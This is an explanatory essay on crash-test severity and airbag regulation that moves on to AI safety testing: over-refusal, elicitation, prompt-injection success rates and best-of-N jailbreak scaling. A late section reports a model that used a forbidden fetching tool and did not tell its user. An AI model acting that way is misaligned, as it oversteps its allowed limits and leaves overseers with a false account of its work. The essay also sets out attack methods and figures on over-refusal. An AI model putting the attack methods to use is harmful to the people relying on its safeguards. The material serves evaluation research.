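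The moving barrier was clearly the best test on these figures, but it needed another two or three years of research. Hollowell and colleagues recommended keeping the rigid wall, whose target population among injured drivers was 62% as large as the moving barrier's.

The ranking is more believable than the percentages. Full-width crashes with no intrusion accounted for 16% of all serious injuries, but that figure is based on only four cases. The 30 mph cutoff also excluded all six deaths in the sample's full-width crashes.

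Hollowell and colleagues also made the large assumption that a car designed to protect people in a given test would protect them in milder crashes of the same kind. A car with a very stiff front or a very forceful airbag might protect people well at the test speed but less well at lower speeds. If the assumption is wrong, we can't tell from a test's target population how many people the test helps.

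### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

For four decades researchers have disagreed about whether cars that do well in NCAP protect people better on the road. Grush, Marsh and South (1983) compared NCAP results for the first few model years with national fatality records. For every million registered cars, 207 drivers a year died in models that had met the head injury limit, against 217 in models that had not. Death rates varied far more within each group than between the two. Later critics used injury records. Lavelle (2001) found no correlation between the dummies' readings and people's injuries in real crashes that matched the NCAP test. Nirula and colleagues (2004) controlled for other differences between crashes and concluded that head and chest readings were poor predictors of brain and chest injuries.

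Some of this may come from noise in the test. NHTSA had three laboratories crash 14 Chevrolet Citations built one after another on the production line. The standard deviation of the driver dummy's head score was 26% of the average. With that much variation between nearly identical cars, a modest difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, thought the fatality records had another problem, which was that deaths per registered car depend heavily on who drives the car. Among 1985–87 models, the Volvo 740/760 had 60 deaths per million cars a year and the Chevrolet Corvette had 520, almost nine times as many, which is too large a difference to attribute to crash protection alone. Adjusting for the drivers' age and sex and the size of the car didn't solve the problem. The Chevrolet Nova was essentially a Toyota Corolla, but its fatality rate was 95%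 of the rate predicted from these factors, while the four-door Corolla's was 70%.

Kahane studied head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore belts and at least one died. Because both drivers are in the same crash, whether one of them was speeding or drunk has little effect on which one dies. That depends mainly on how well each car protects its driver, each car's weight, and each driver's age and sex. Kahane adjusted for weight, age and sex to isolate the effect of protection. He found 396 collisions in which NCAP had tested both models or close equivalents.

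In 125 of them, one model's driver dummy had recorded more than 56 g in the chest and the other's had recorded 56 g or less. In the cars with the higher readings, 80 drivers died, where weight, age and sex predicted 68.2. In the cars with the lower readings, 74 died and the prediction was 77.6. The reduction in risk for the better cars was

1 − (74 / 80) / (77.6 / 68.2) = 19%

Kahane estimated that, in a head-on collision between two cars of equal weight, the driver of a car with acceptable test scores was 15 to 25% less likely to die than the driver of a car with poor scores. The reduction was 14% when cars were compared by head score and 20% when they were compared by the load on the thighs.

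Kahane chose the 56 g boundary because it gave the largest difference for a sample of about that size, and choosing a boundary this way tends to exaggerate the result. But the legal limit of 60 g, which he did not choose, gave a reduction of 24% in 92 collisions, so the finding doesn't depend on his choice of boundary. The thigh result is odd, since leg injuries alone rarely kill. The most likely explanation is that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measure, so even a thigh reading partly reflects the design of the rest of the car.

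Kahane's method fits the question better than fatality rates do, and his result is the best evidence that NCAP scores were related to survival. But it covers only deaths in head-on collisions between cars built from 1979 to 1991. Lavelle and Nirula and colleagues studied injuries, many of which happen in milder crashes, and a test with a delta-V of 39 mph could predict who survives a violent collision without predicting who gets hurt in a moderate one. Kahane also found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptionally good scores and cars with average ones, so the ratings could help a buyer avoid a bad car but were much less useful for choosing between decent ones.

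GAO's *Highway Safety*, a 1995 review, found a statistically significant relationship between fatality rates and the injuries NCAP predicted. But it also questioned whether the test results were consistent and warned that unreliable scores could mislead buyers.

The evidence for the IIHS offset ratings is similar. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) found a clear trend towards lower fatality risk in better-rated vehicles, although the trend wasn't statistically significant for every group. Vehicles rated good generally had lower fatality rates than those rated poor, but the rates for the two middle ratings didn't always fall in between.

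### What a test speed could aim at

Nearly every car would pass a test that copied the typical crash. Judging by the table, such a crash has a delta-V below 20 mph, where fewer than one belted person in a thousand is severely injured. Dummy readings also wouldn't help much in telling the cars apart, because the research behind the head injury curves includes only three impacts with scores below 300, and most severe injuries on the road happen in crashes whose risk corresponds to a score in that range.

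A test could also target the median severe injury, with half of such injuries in milder crashes and half in more violent ones. IIHS says it tests at the median speed of crashes with severe injuries, and the table supports this surprisingly well. The software estimates the 40 mph offset test at 27 mph on average, and half of the severe injuries happened at or below about 26 mph. But whether a test speed is typical depends on which injuries are counted. When the lower grade of serious injuries is included, the same test is well above the middle, since almost 80% of serious or worse injuries in offset crashes happened at or below its severity.

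DeMattia (2024), in *Why the IIHS Doesn't Crash Test for Speeds Above 40 MPH*, reported the institute's other reason for not testing at higher speeds. Raul Arbelaez, who runs its crash laboratory, said that moving from 40 to 50 mph would add more than 50% to the crash energy (about 56%) and could make cars less safe in milder crashes. By the table's figures, halving the risk in the 35–40 mph band would prevent about 4% of severe injuries and deaths, while raising the risk below 30 mph by a tenth would add more than 5%. A small increase in risk in common crashes could therefore outweigh a large reduction in rare ones, though this doesn't prove that faster tests would cause such an increase.

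The remaining option, covering nearly all deaths, would require a far more violent test. About a quarter of the severe injuries and deaths in the table happened at 40 mph or more. Public Citizen argued for faster tests using a chart in which deaths in frontal crashes peaked between 40 and 60 mph. But the chart used travel speed instead of delta-V, so it made those crashes look more violent than they were.

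The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Speeds on Drivers and Vehicles* (2021) shows how much injury risk a carmaker would have to reduce if test speeds rose. In tests run with IIHS, three 2010 Honda CR-Vs, a model with the top rating, hit an offset barrier at 40, 50 and 56 mph. The driver dummy's readings implied a 15% risk of serious or worse injury at 40 mph, 59% at 50 and 78% at 56.

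At 50 mph the car's structure still rated good, but the dummy's injury readings were poor. IIHS's *New crash tests show modest speed increases can have deadly consequences* (2021) explains that the steering wheel moved upward, so the dummy's head went through the airbag and its face hit the wheel. This supports faster tests, because a carmaker might be able to fix the problem with a better steering column and airbag instead of a stiffer car. The 40 mph test could not have revealed the problem, and by 2021 it no longer distinguished between new vehicles, because all of them had earned a good rating since 2013.

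The most important measure of a test is how many injuries it prevents. For each speed band, this is the number of people exposed multiplied by the reduction in their risk when carmakers redesign for the test, though a redesign can also increase the risk. The records give a fair idea of how many people are exposed, but the change in risk is much harder to know in advance, as the carmakers' conflicting predictions about a stricter NCAP test showed.

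Turning a recorded delta-V into a test speed isn't simple, even with an agreed target. Suppose NHTSA wanted a rigid barrier test to match the median severe injury, which has a recorded delta-V of 26 mph. If that figure is right, the car should hit the wall at about 24 mph, because the rebound adds about 2 mph. If the software underestimates delta-V by 20%, the true figure is more than 32 mph and the car should hit the wall at about 30 mph.

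## The airbag dispute over testing at 25 or 30 mph

Airbag testing is the clearest case of a crash test condition that contributed to deaths in crashes the test didn't cover. Until March 1997, Standard 208 required cars with airbags to protect a dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a rigid barrier, both with and without a seat belt. The unbelted test is harder at the same speed, so carmakers designed their airbags mainly to pass that test, then ran the belted one to check for anomalies, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the rule that eventually changed the test.

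In a 30 mph crash, the airbag has a few hundredths of a second to fill before an unbelted occupant reaches the steering wheel or dashboard. It then has to absorb most of the occupant's energy. The energy it absorbs is its force multiplied by the distance over which it pushes, so to stop an unbelted man, the bag has to be deep or push hard. A deeper bag needs more gas in the same short time.

### How airbags killed people

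An airbag's force is greatest as it begins to inflate. It can injure someone touching or nearly touching it when it bursts through its cover, and again when it unfolds and expands around their head or chest. Most airbags of the time had one level of power, so they inflated as forcefully in a minor crash as in a violent one. Most of the people they killed were in fairly slow crashes, and NHTSA thought those people would probably have survived without serious injury if the airbag had not inflated.

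The 30 mph test could not reveal this danger because the dummy sat well back from the airbag, with its seat in the middle of the track.

By 1 April 2000, NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 158 people: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. It was still investigating another 38 deaths. It estimated that airbags had saved 5,303 people between 1986 and 1 March 2000, or about 34 for each confirmed death. The ratio was about 75 to 1 for drivers but only about 8 to 1 for passengers, with an estimated 807 passengers saved and 98 killed.

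The test was only one of the causes. Of the 92 children, 18 were infants in rear-facing seats in front of a passenger airbag, with their heads right next to it. Nearly all the other 74 were riding without a belt or child seat, so they moved towards the dashboard when the driver braked before the crash. NHTSA could confirm proper use of lap and shoulder belts for only 18 of the 60 drivers.

Regulators had known about the risk for years. In 1981 Minicars, a NHTSA contractor, reported that it had built and tested devices to stop passenger airbags from harming children who were too close to them, including inflators with two levels of power. When the Department of Transportation required automatic protection in 1984, it acknowledged the danger and listed such inflators among the possible remedies, but let carmakers decide whether to use them. Syson-Hille and Associates, a firm that commented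 on the 2000 rule, argued that poor airbag designs, not the 30 mph test, had caused the deaths. But carmakers could pass the test with a dangerous airbag, even though it didn't require one.

### The sled test

In March 1997 NHTSA temporarily let carmakers use a sled test instead of the unbelted crash test, so that they could weaken their airbags quickly. In a sled test, engineers put the car on rails, accelerate it sharply backwards and fire the airbags at a preset moment. Nothing hits the car, so the test can't show how well its front crumples or whether its sensors would fire the airbags in time. The sled test was still nominally a 30 mph test, but NHTSA estimated that it was equivalent to a barrier crash at 22 mph, which has 54% as much energy as one at 30 mph.

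According to Hollowell and colleagues, NHTSA forecast in 1997 that reducing airbag power by 20 to 35% would save 47 of the 140 children whom airbags would otherwise kill over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles. It also forecast that between 45 and 409 adults would die in violent crashes because the weaker airbags would protect them less.

By 2000, NHTSA had seen no sign of a loss of protection in frontal crashes, though it had only about two years of data. Carmakers had not weakened their airbags as much as the sled test allowed. On average, pressure in the driver's airbag rose 22% more slowly in 1998 models than in 1997 models, and pressure in the passenger's airbag rose 14% more slowly. Some carmakers also moved the driver's airbag deeper into the steering wheel or changed how it folded.

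Meanwhile, airbags were killing fewer people. In their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 airbag-induced deaths per million registered vehicles, 66% fewer than the 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models. The redesign doesn't explain the whole drop, because parents were also moving their children to the back seat. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers who rode in the back rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999. The share in front therefore fell by two thirds, although some of that change happened before the period NHTSA was comparing.

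In June 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a permanent rule requiring cars to better protect people of different sizes, whether or not they wore belts, while minimizing the risk of injury and death from airbags. The statute didn't set a test speed.

### The case for each speed

NHTSA first proposed returning to the 30 mph barrier crash, and carmakers wanted to keep the sled test. After NHTSA revised its proposal in November 1999, nearly everyone accepted a barrier crash with two unbelted dummies, one the size of an average man and the other the size of a small woman, but they still disagreed about whether its top speed should be 25 or 30 mph. A car at 30 mph is moving 20% faster than one at 25 mph and has 44% more kinetic energy.

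The carmakers, the airbag suppliers, IIHS and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, supported 25 mph. They argued that the weaker airbags were working well and that a 30 mph test could bring back the aggressive ones. General Motors said the male and small female dummies needed different airbags at 30 mph. The man needed a deep airbag, which was more likely to injure a small woman sitting close to it, while a shallower one that suited her would not reliably protect him. The company said one depth could work for both at 25 mph.

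IIHS also warned that airbags were dangerous in fast crashes. It said they were the most likely cause of the fatal injuries in about 15% of frontal crash deaths among drivers of cars with airbags. It knew of no otherwise survivable frontal crash in which an airbag had been too weak.

Public Citizen, Consumers Union, the Center for Auto Safety and Parents for Safer Air Bags supported 30 mph. They said that half of deaths in frontal crashes happened at a delta-V above 30 mph, so a 30 mph test was typical of the crashes that killed people. Public Citizen also recalled that General Motors had said in the 1980s it could pass a 25 mph unbelted test with "friendly interiors" and no airbag. If that was true, a carmaker might pass a 25 mph test with an airbag that did very little.

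### What NHTSA's crashes showed

*High Speed Unbelted Test Requirement of FMVSS No. 208* (2000) reports the results of NHTSA's crash tests of a range of 1998 and 1999 models with unbelted dummies. These vehicles had the redesigned airbags, and their makers did not have to pass a test with the small female dummy.

| Dummy | Speed | Vehicles crashed | Met every driver limit | Met every passenger limit |
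|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average man | 30 mph | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Average man | 25 mph | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Small woman | 30 mph | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Small woman | 25 mph | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Most vehicles with redesigned airbags already passed the 30 mph test with the male dummy, which is strong evidence against the claim that such a test would generally require more powerful airbags. But carmakers have to certify every version of a model, and results can vary between versions. NHTSA measured a driver chest reading of 44 g in a 1998 Explorer, while Ford measured 58 g in a different version, just under the limit of 60 g.

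The carmakers had a stronger case for the dummy representing a small woman. With this dummy, only three of the seven vehicles met every limit at both seats at 30 mph. Ford also supplied prototypes of its 2000 Taurus, which had a two-stage airbag, and they failed with both dummies. But the 1998 Taurus had passed with both, so newer technology alone didn't guarantee a better result.

The dummy's distance from the airbag made a big difference. NHTSA put the female dummy's seat all the way forward, which left 6.1 inches between its chest and the steering wheel in the prototype Taurus, compared with 7.5 inches in the 1998 model. When NHTSA crashed a production 2000 Taurus with the driver's seat 3 inches further back, chest compression fell from 54.4 mm to 49.5 mm, below the 52 mm limit. Researchers at the University of Michigan had found that even drivers the dummy's size generally don't sit all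 the way forward. NHTSA kept the position because some people did sit there, so the test was deliberately severe in both seating position and speed.

The 1999 Saturn SL1 passed at 30 mph with both dummies, by a margin of at least 20%, although its driver airbag held only 42 liters, compared with a fleet average of about 54. The car also passed a test of whether that airbag would injure a small woman right next to it. So a single-stage airbag could protect a man in a violent crash without endangering a small woman at the wheel. But the passenger airbag failed the tests with child dummies, so the car would have needed a sensor to switch it off when a child was in the seat.

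The Toyota Tacoma failed with the small female dummy at both speeds because its passenger airbag was badly designed. The airbag pushed the dummy's head backwards while its chest kept moving forward, and the neck injury score, which has a limit of 1.0, was 2.29 at 30 mph and 1.82 at 25. With the male dummy, the score was 0.48 at 30 mph but 1.01 at 25, so the Tacoma passed the harder test and narrowly failed the easier one. A single pair of crashes could differ by chance, but the result is a reason not to assume that a car that passes at one speed will also pass at lower ones.

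NHTSA also reviewed 57 deaths of people with airbags in frontal crashes with a delta-V of at least 25 mph. The airbag had caused 11 of the deaths, which supports IIHS's warning about fast crashes. But among the cases from 1998 and the first half of 1999, NHTSA found four in which the airbag had been too weak and two in which it had been too strong. The four cases show that IIHS was wrong to suggest that airbags always had enough power, although six cases are too few to tell which problem was more common.

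### Why NHTSA chose 25 mph

In May 2000 NHTSA set the top speed at 25 mph, though it agreed with the safety groups about much of the evidence. It accepted that a 30 mph test would not require a general return to stronger airbags. It had first been inclined to start at 25 mph and phase in 30 mph for 2008 to 2010 models. It changed its mind because it couldn't predict whether carmakers could meet a 30 mph test without making airbags more dangerous to people close to them.

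The rule also added tests for that danger. Carmakers had to either install sensors that switched off the passenger airbag when a young child was in the seat, or show that the airbag was safe by firing it with child dummies placed against the dashboard. On the driver's side, they could fire the airbag with the small female dummy against the steering wheel. NHTSA estimated that if every vehicle had pre-1998 airbags, they would kill 187 people a year in slow crashes, and that the best combination of technologies could save up to 179 of them.

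Two-stage airbags show how the new tests could conflict with a 30 mph crash. A carmaker might use the weaker stage for the small woman and the stronger one for the man. But at 30 mph, with her seat all the way forward, even the weaker stage would have to inflate quickly to protect her. The same stage would also fire in slow crashes, where it would have to inflate as gently as possible to avoid hurting someone leaning against it.

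NHTSA left a gap between the requirements for this reason. Any inflation level a car used in crashes up to 16 mph had to pass the tests for people close to the airbag, while the unbelted crash test started at 20 mph. Carmakers could switch from one stage to the other between those speeds. The old unbelted test had applied at any speed up to 30 mph, and NHTSA worried that testing unbelted dummies at low speeds would encourage carmakers to make airbags fire in crashes where people were better off without them.

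Testing at 25 mph could lead to more deaths if carmakers did only what the test required. In that case, NHTSA estimated, airbags designed for 30 mph would save 229 or 394 more lives than airbags designed for 25, depending on the method. They could also cause 1,345 more serious injuries, though that figure assumed single-stage airbags. NHTSA thought carmakers were unlikely to do the minimum, because they had not done so under the sled test, would save little money by it and would soon have to pass a belted test at 35 mph. It therefore expected the 25 mph test to reduce protection only slightly. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2000) called the lower speed the "path of least risk for occupants who have been most at risk".

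This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, since the first airbags had harmed children and small women most, and a second failure could have turned the public against airbags. But it relied on carmakers continuing to build better airbags than the test required. Public Citizen and its allies objected that nobody could enforce such a promise. NHTSA replied that it had based its prediction mostly on carmakers' incentives, and it planned to report every year on how far their cars exceeded the 25 mph requirement.

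A week before the announcement, Public Citizen's president gave a different explanation in *White House Decision to Lower Air Bag Safety Standard Will Harm Public* (Claybrook, 2000). She said the White House budget office had overruled the Transportation Department's plan to test at 25 mph for four years and then at 30 mph. NHTSA's description of its first inclination closely matches that plan, so the plan probably existed. The text of the rule confirms that the budget office reviewed the rule, but it gives only safety reasons for the change.

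Claybrook also called the 25 mph speed permanent, but NHTSA issued it as an interim decision and promised to collect more data before making a final one. The speed outlasted the interim period, and the 2008 edition of Standard 208 still set 25 mph as the top speed for tests with unbelted dummies.

### A test for the opposite harm

The old standard had one severe condition and no test of what an airbag designed for it might do to people in other conditions, which was a bigger problem than the 30 mph speed. The Saturn's driver airbag showed that a car could pass at 30 mph without endangering a small woman close to the wheel, and the Tacoma showed that an airbag could be dangerous at 25 mph. A milder test reduced the pressure to make airbags powerful, but only the tests with dummies right next to the airbag measured the danger directly.

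An AI developer can make the same mistake by testing a model only against attacks. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless. A less extreme model might refuse a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose or an engineer trying to fix a security flaw. Researchers call this over-refusal, and an attack test can't detect it because it includes no legitimate requests.

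Anthropic ran into this problem with the filters it described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a new version and measured both kinds of failure. In automated tests, the new filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of ordinary conversations with Claude, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was not statistically significant, but if accurate, it means 3,800 more refusals per million conversations.

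## What makes an AI test more or less severe

In the airbag dispute, everyone knew how a 25 mph test differed from a 30 mph one. AI tests have no single measure of severity like speed. Testers choose how hard to work at bringing out a model's abilities, how many attempts an attacker gets, and how skilled and well informed the attacker is. They also choose which safeguards stay on, which tools the model gets, how long its task is, and how much pressure it is under. These conditions have no common unit, so nobody can say in general whether 200 attempts by an unskilled attacker make a harder test than ten by an expert.

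Whether a change makes a test more or less severe can depend on the kind of test. Switching off the safeguards makes a capability evaluation more severe, but in a safeguard evaluation it removes the thing being tested.

### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on similar tasks, getting around its safeguards, and building software that lets it use tools or work in repeated steps. More elicitation makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

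The institute planned three levels of effort. The first is automated testing, which takes a few days. If that turns up something worrying, testers spend one or two weeks on work that includes manual elicitation. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert attacks and sometimes studies with human volunteers. The institute thought its methods still fell well short of what a well-motivated attacker could get out of a model. But elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they then score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

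Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test with strong elicitation. Anthropic tested whether the model could run a political influence campaign on simulated social media, using a "helpful-only" version trained less to refuse harmful requests. This version scored 23.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage voters and 26 on one to inflame social divisions. The finished model refused both tasks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends prompting each model consistently when comparing models.

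### Attackers and safeguards

Many recent published figures on attacks concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user.

In September 2026 Anthropic published two such tests of Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tasks. One used a fixed collection of attacks that people had devised in public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker had a 0.3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The other used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test's own 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

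The second attacker had more attempts and faced different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the value of inside knowledge alone. Anthropic calls this test's threat model "deliberately permissive" because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. Access to the target helps even more. The automated attacker had practiced on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it broke all 40 scenarios when that model's extended reasoning was off. The attacker a test should assume depends on the harm in question, but readers at least need to know which attacker it assumed.

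Safeguards can change a result just as much. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a test of attacks on the model while it used a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, 6.5% with the safeguards then in use, and none with an updated set. Anthropic developed the updated set in response to these results, so its perfect score is better evidence that the update fixed known weaknesses than that it would stop new attacks.

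### Tools, tasks and pressure

Giving a model more tools also gives attackers more ways to attack it. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

Testers can also make the task longer or its surroundings more hostile. In the influence campaign test, Anthropic first varied how much the simulated platforms obstructed the model. From July it instead varied the number of fake accounts, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign, which changed what "the highest difficulty" meant. It also changed the scoring. In June, Opus 4.8 had done better than Mythos 5 at discouraging voters, completing 73% of the success criteria to Mythos 5's 67%. On the new version, Mythos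 5 did better, scoring 24 points to Opus 4.8's 21.

A harder task can still be a less severe test if its conditions are easier. The simulated computer networks in which the UK institute tested GPT-5.5 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Those conditions suit a capability evaluation, but success under them doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended network.

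Limits on time and computing also affect what a result means. A model that fails within a limit might have succeeded with a higher one, so its failure is weaker evidence that it can't do the task than a failure with no limit would be. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected one line of its Opus 4.8 card from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

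Pressure matters most in propensity evaluations. Opus 5 declined all 300 of Anthropic's single harmful requests about elections. It responded appropriately 91% of the time in 120 longer conversations, based on 12 scenarios, in which a simulated user gradually asked for more. Anthropic did not test the same requests both ways, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios rather than the user's persistence.

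A scenario can also tempt a model to misbehave without anyone asking it to. During internal use at Anthropic, Opus 5 had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with a command-line tool. When the approved tool couldn't open a page, the model reasoned its way around the rule, used the forbidden tool and didn't tell the user. A tester could build this kind of conflict and increase the temptation by making the blocked page more important to the task, as long as the model didn't recognize the test.

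### Counting attempts

The number of attempts is the closest equivalent to speed in a crash test. Testers can count attempts, repeat a test with the same number, and plot how the result changes as the number rises. More attempts help an attacker because a model's answers vary randomly, so a request that fails once may succeed on the tenth try.

If every request had the same chance p of success on each independent attempt, the share of requests an attacker could break within N attempts would be

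1 − (1 − p)^N

Real success rates usually rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if every attempt had the same chance of working. On a prompt injection benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A uniform 4.7% chance would have produced 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Some targets must be much harder than others, so attackers succeed against the easy ones early and further attempts mostly go to the hard ones.

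One way to describe this variation is to draw each request's chance p from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average chance is a / (a + b). The share of requests that an attacker breaks within N attempts is then

1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a standard function that also scales the distribution so that its total probability is 1.

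Suppose two systems both fail 10% of the time on a single attempt. System A has a = 1 and b = 9, and system B has a = 0.5 and b = 4.5. The table also includes a system in which every request has exactly a 10% chance of failing.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 10% | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 45% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 92% | 80% |
| Attempts needed to break 90% | 22 | 81 | about 420 |

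For system A, the share still unbroken after N attempts simplifies to 9 / (9 + N), which falls to 10% after 81 attempts. For system B, the share is roughly 2.06 / √N when N is large, so it falls to 10% after about 420 attempts.

The systems differ because B has more requests that almost never succeed. About 23% of B's requests have less than a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding per attempt, compared with 9% of A's. The averages match because B also has more requests that succeed very easily. A tester who tries each request once would call the systems equally safe, but an attacker needs five times as many attempts on B as on A to succeed with 90% of the requests.

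When N is large, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to 1 / N^a. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the share to about a tenth of its previous value for system A, but only to about a third for system B.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this formula could save testers work. Best-of-N sampling gives the attacker N attempts, of which only one needs to succeed. The researchers ran three automated attackers on 159 harmful requests from a public benchmark. One randomly altered the spelling and capitals in a request, another added machine-written text, and the third rewrote the request using a range of strategies. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two automated judges decided which answers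 counted as harmful. This gave 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge.

For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts at every request, so they knew the true share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts. They then fitted a and b using only 100 attempts per request and predicted the share broken within 1,000. To reduce the error, they started from the share actually broken within 100 attempts and used the fitted a only to project how fast the remaining requests would be broken.

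The new method's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method is less accurate because, if all 100 attempts at a request fail, it sets the chance of success at zero and predicts that further attempts will never succeed. In the random-spelling attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.6% according to one judge. The simpler method predicted 77.2% and the new one 89.4%.

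Which attack worked better also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, adding machine-written text did better than random spelling on a single attempt, so a tester limited to one attempt would have judged it the stronger attack. But random spelling had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the machine-written text.

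Feng and colleagues propose turning the question around and reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to break a chosen share of requests. They call this Budget@τ, where τ is the target share. If an attacker has broken a share S of requests within n attempts, the estimate is

Budget@τ = n × [(1 − S) / (1 − τ)]^(1/a)

For system B, about 20.2% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. The estimated number of attempts needed to break 90% is 100 × (0.202 / 0.1)², or about 408, close to the true figure of about 420. One passage in the paper links a small value of a to a small budget, but the paper's formula implies a large one.

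Feng and colleagues checked the estimate on three real combinations, using 200 attempts per request to predict the budget for breaking 95% of requests. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. An error of up to 19% is tolerable when the budgets of different systems differ severalfold. Budget@τ is also easier to interpret than a success rate, since it measures how much work an attacker must do to break a system. It is the closest measure in AI testing to the highest speed at which a car can hit a wall without its occupants being badly hurt.

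### Where the formula could fail

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that clearly fitted only nine of the 12 combinations. It also implies that every request breaks eventually. If filters block some requests completely, the curve will level off below 100%, and breaking 95% of requests may be impossible with any number of attempts. The researchers offer a version of the formula that allows for this, but 100 failed attempts are too few to distinguish an unbreakable request from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking on each attempt.

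*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the shape of the curve at large numbers of attempts. Biroli's model assumes fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution implies, so the exponent that the formula treats as fixed slowly rises with the number of attempts. When fitted to at most 100 attempts, it predicted results at 10,000 attempts on small open models. If Biroli is right, budgets calculated for very large numbers of attempts will tend to be too high and make systems look safer than they are. Feng and colleagues' method also underestimated the attacker's success more often than it overestimated it.

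Biroli also shows that an attacker can increase the number of attempts by trying more variations of a request or by collecting more answers to each variation. The two don't have the same effect, so two tests with 1,000 attempts each could differ in severity.

Both papers also assume that attempts are independent. A person who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts than the formula predicts, and someone the company bans after five suspicious requests may never reach that number.

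### Rules for counting a success

The result also depends on how testers turn attempts into a score. Best-of-N testing counts a request as a success for the attacker if any attempt works, so more attempts raise the score. *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires every attempt to work, to find out which attacks are reliable, so more attempts lower the score. With three attempts on system A, the success rate is 25% under the first rule and less than 0.5% under the second.

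*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to attacks that took more steps to succeed, so a system that takes longer to break looks safer than one that fails immediately. *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's average effort by the success rate to get the effort per successful attack, then compares it with the same figure for an undefended model. Either measure is reasonable when the attacker has limited resources. But for a harm that only has to happen once, the attacker's first success matters more than the average effort.

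How much safer one model looks than another can depend on whether a test counts successful attempts or scenarios broken. In Anthropic's September coding tests, the automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.68% on Opus 5, a more than threefold difference. But it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 27 on Opus 5, so the two models look fairly similar by that count.

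### Why results from different laboratories don't compare

Even one company's results for the same model can change a lot between reports. In July, the automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its coding attempts on Opus 5 and broke 13 scenarios, less than half as many as in September. It had 200 attempts per scenario both times.

The most likely reason is that Anthropic changed what it tested. The September test was the first to include the finished product's fallback, in which the older Opus 4.8 answers when a filter for cyber or biological misuse blocks a request. Opus 4.8 had been much easier to attack in July, with an attack success rate of 7.03%. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic doesn't list among the models it tested with this fallback, scored almost the same in both reports. If this explanation is right, a safeguard against one harm made the product more vulnerable to another. However, Anthropic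 found that the fallback made no such difference on Gray Swan's fixed collection of attacks.

That collection had changed as well, from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios to 1,804 in 37. Opus 5's failure rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Someone who compared Opus 5's July score with a rival's September score could easily misjudge which was safer.

Results are also hard to compare between companies. Gray Swan tested rival models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Models that had been targets in Gray Swan's competitions also tend to do worse because people had tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out. Anthropic warned that its tests with adaptive attackers are not directly comparable across providers.

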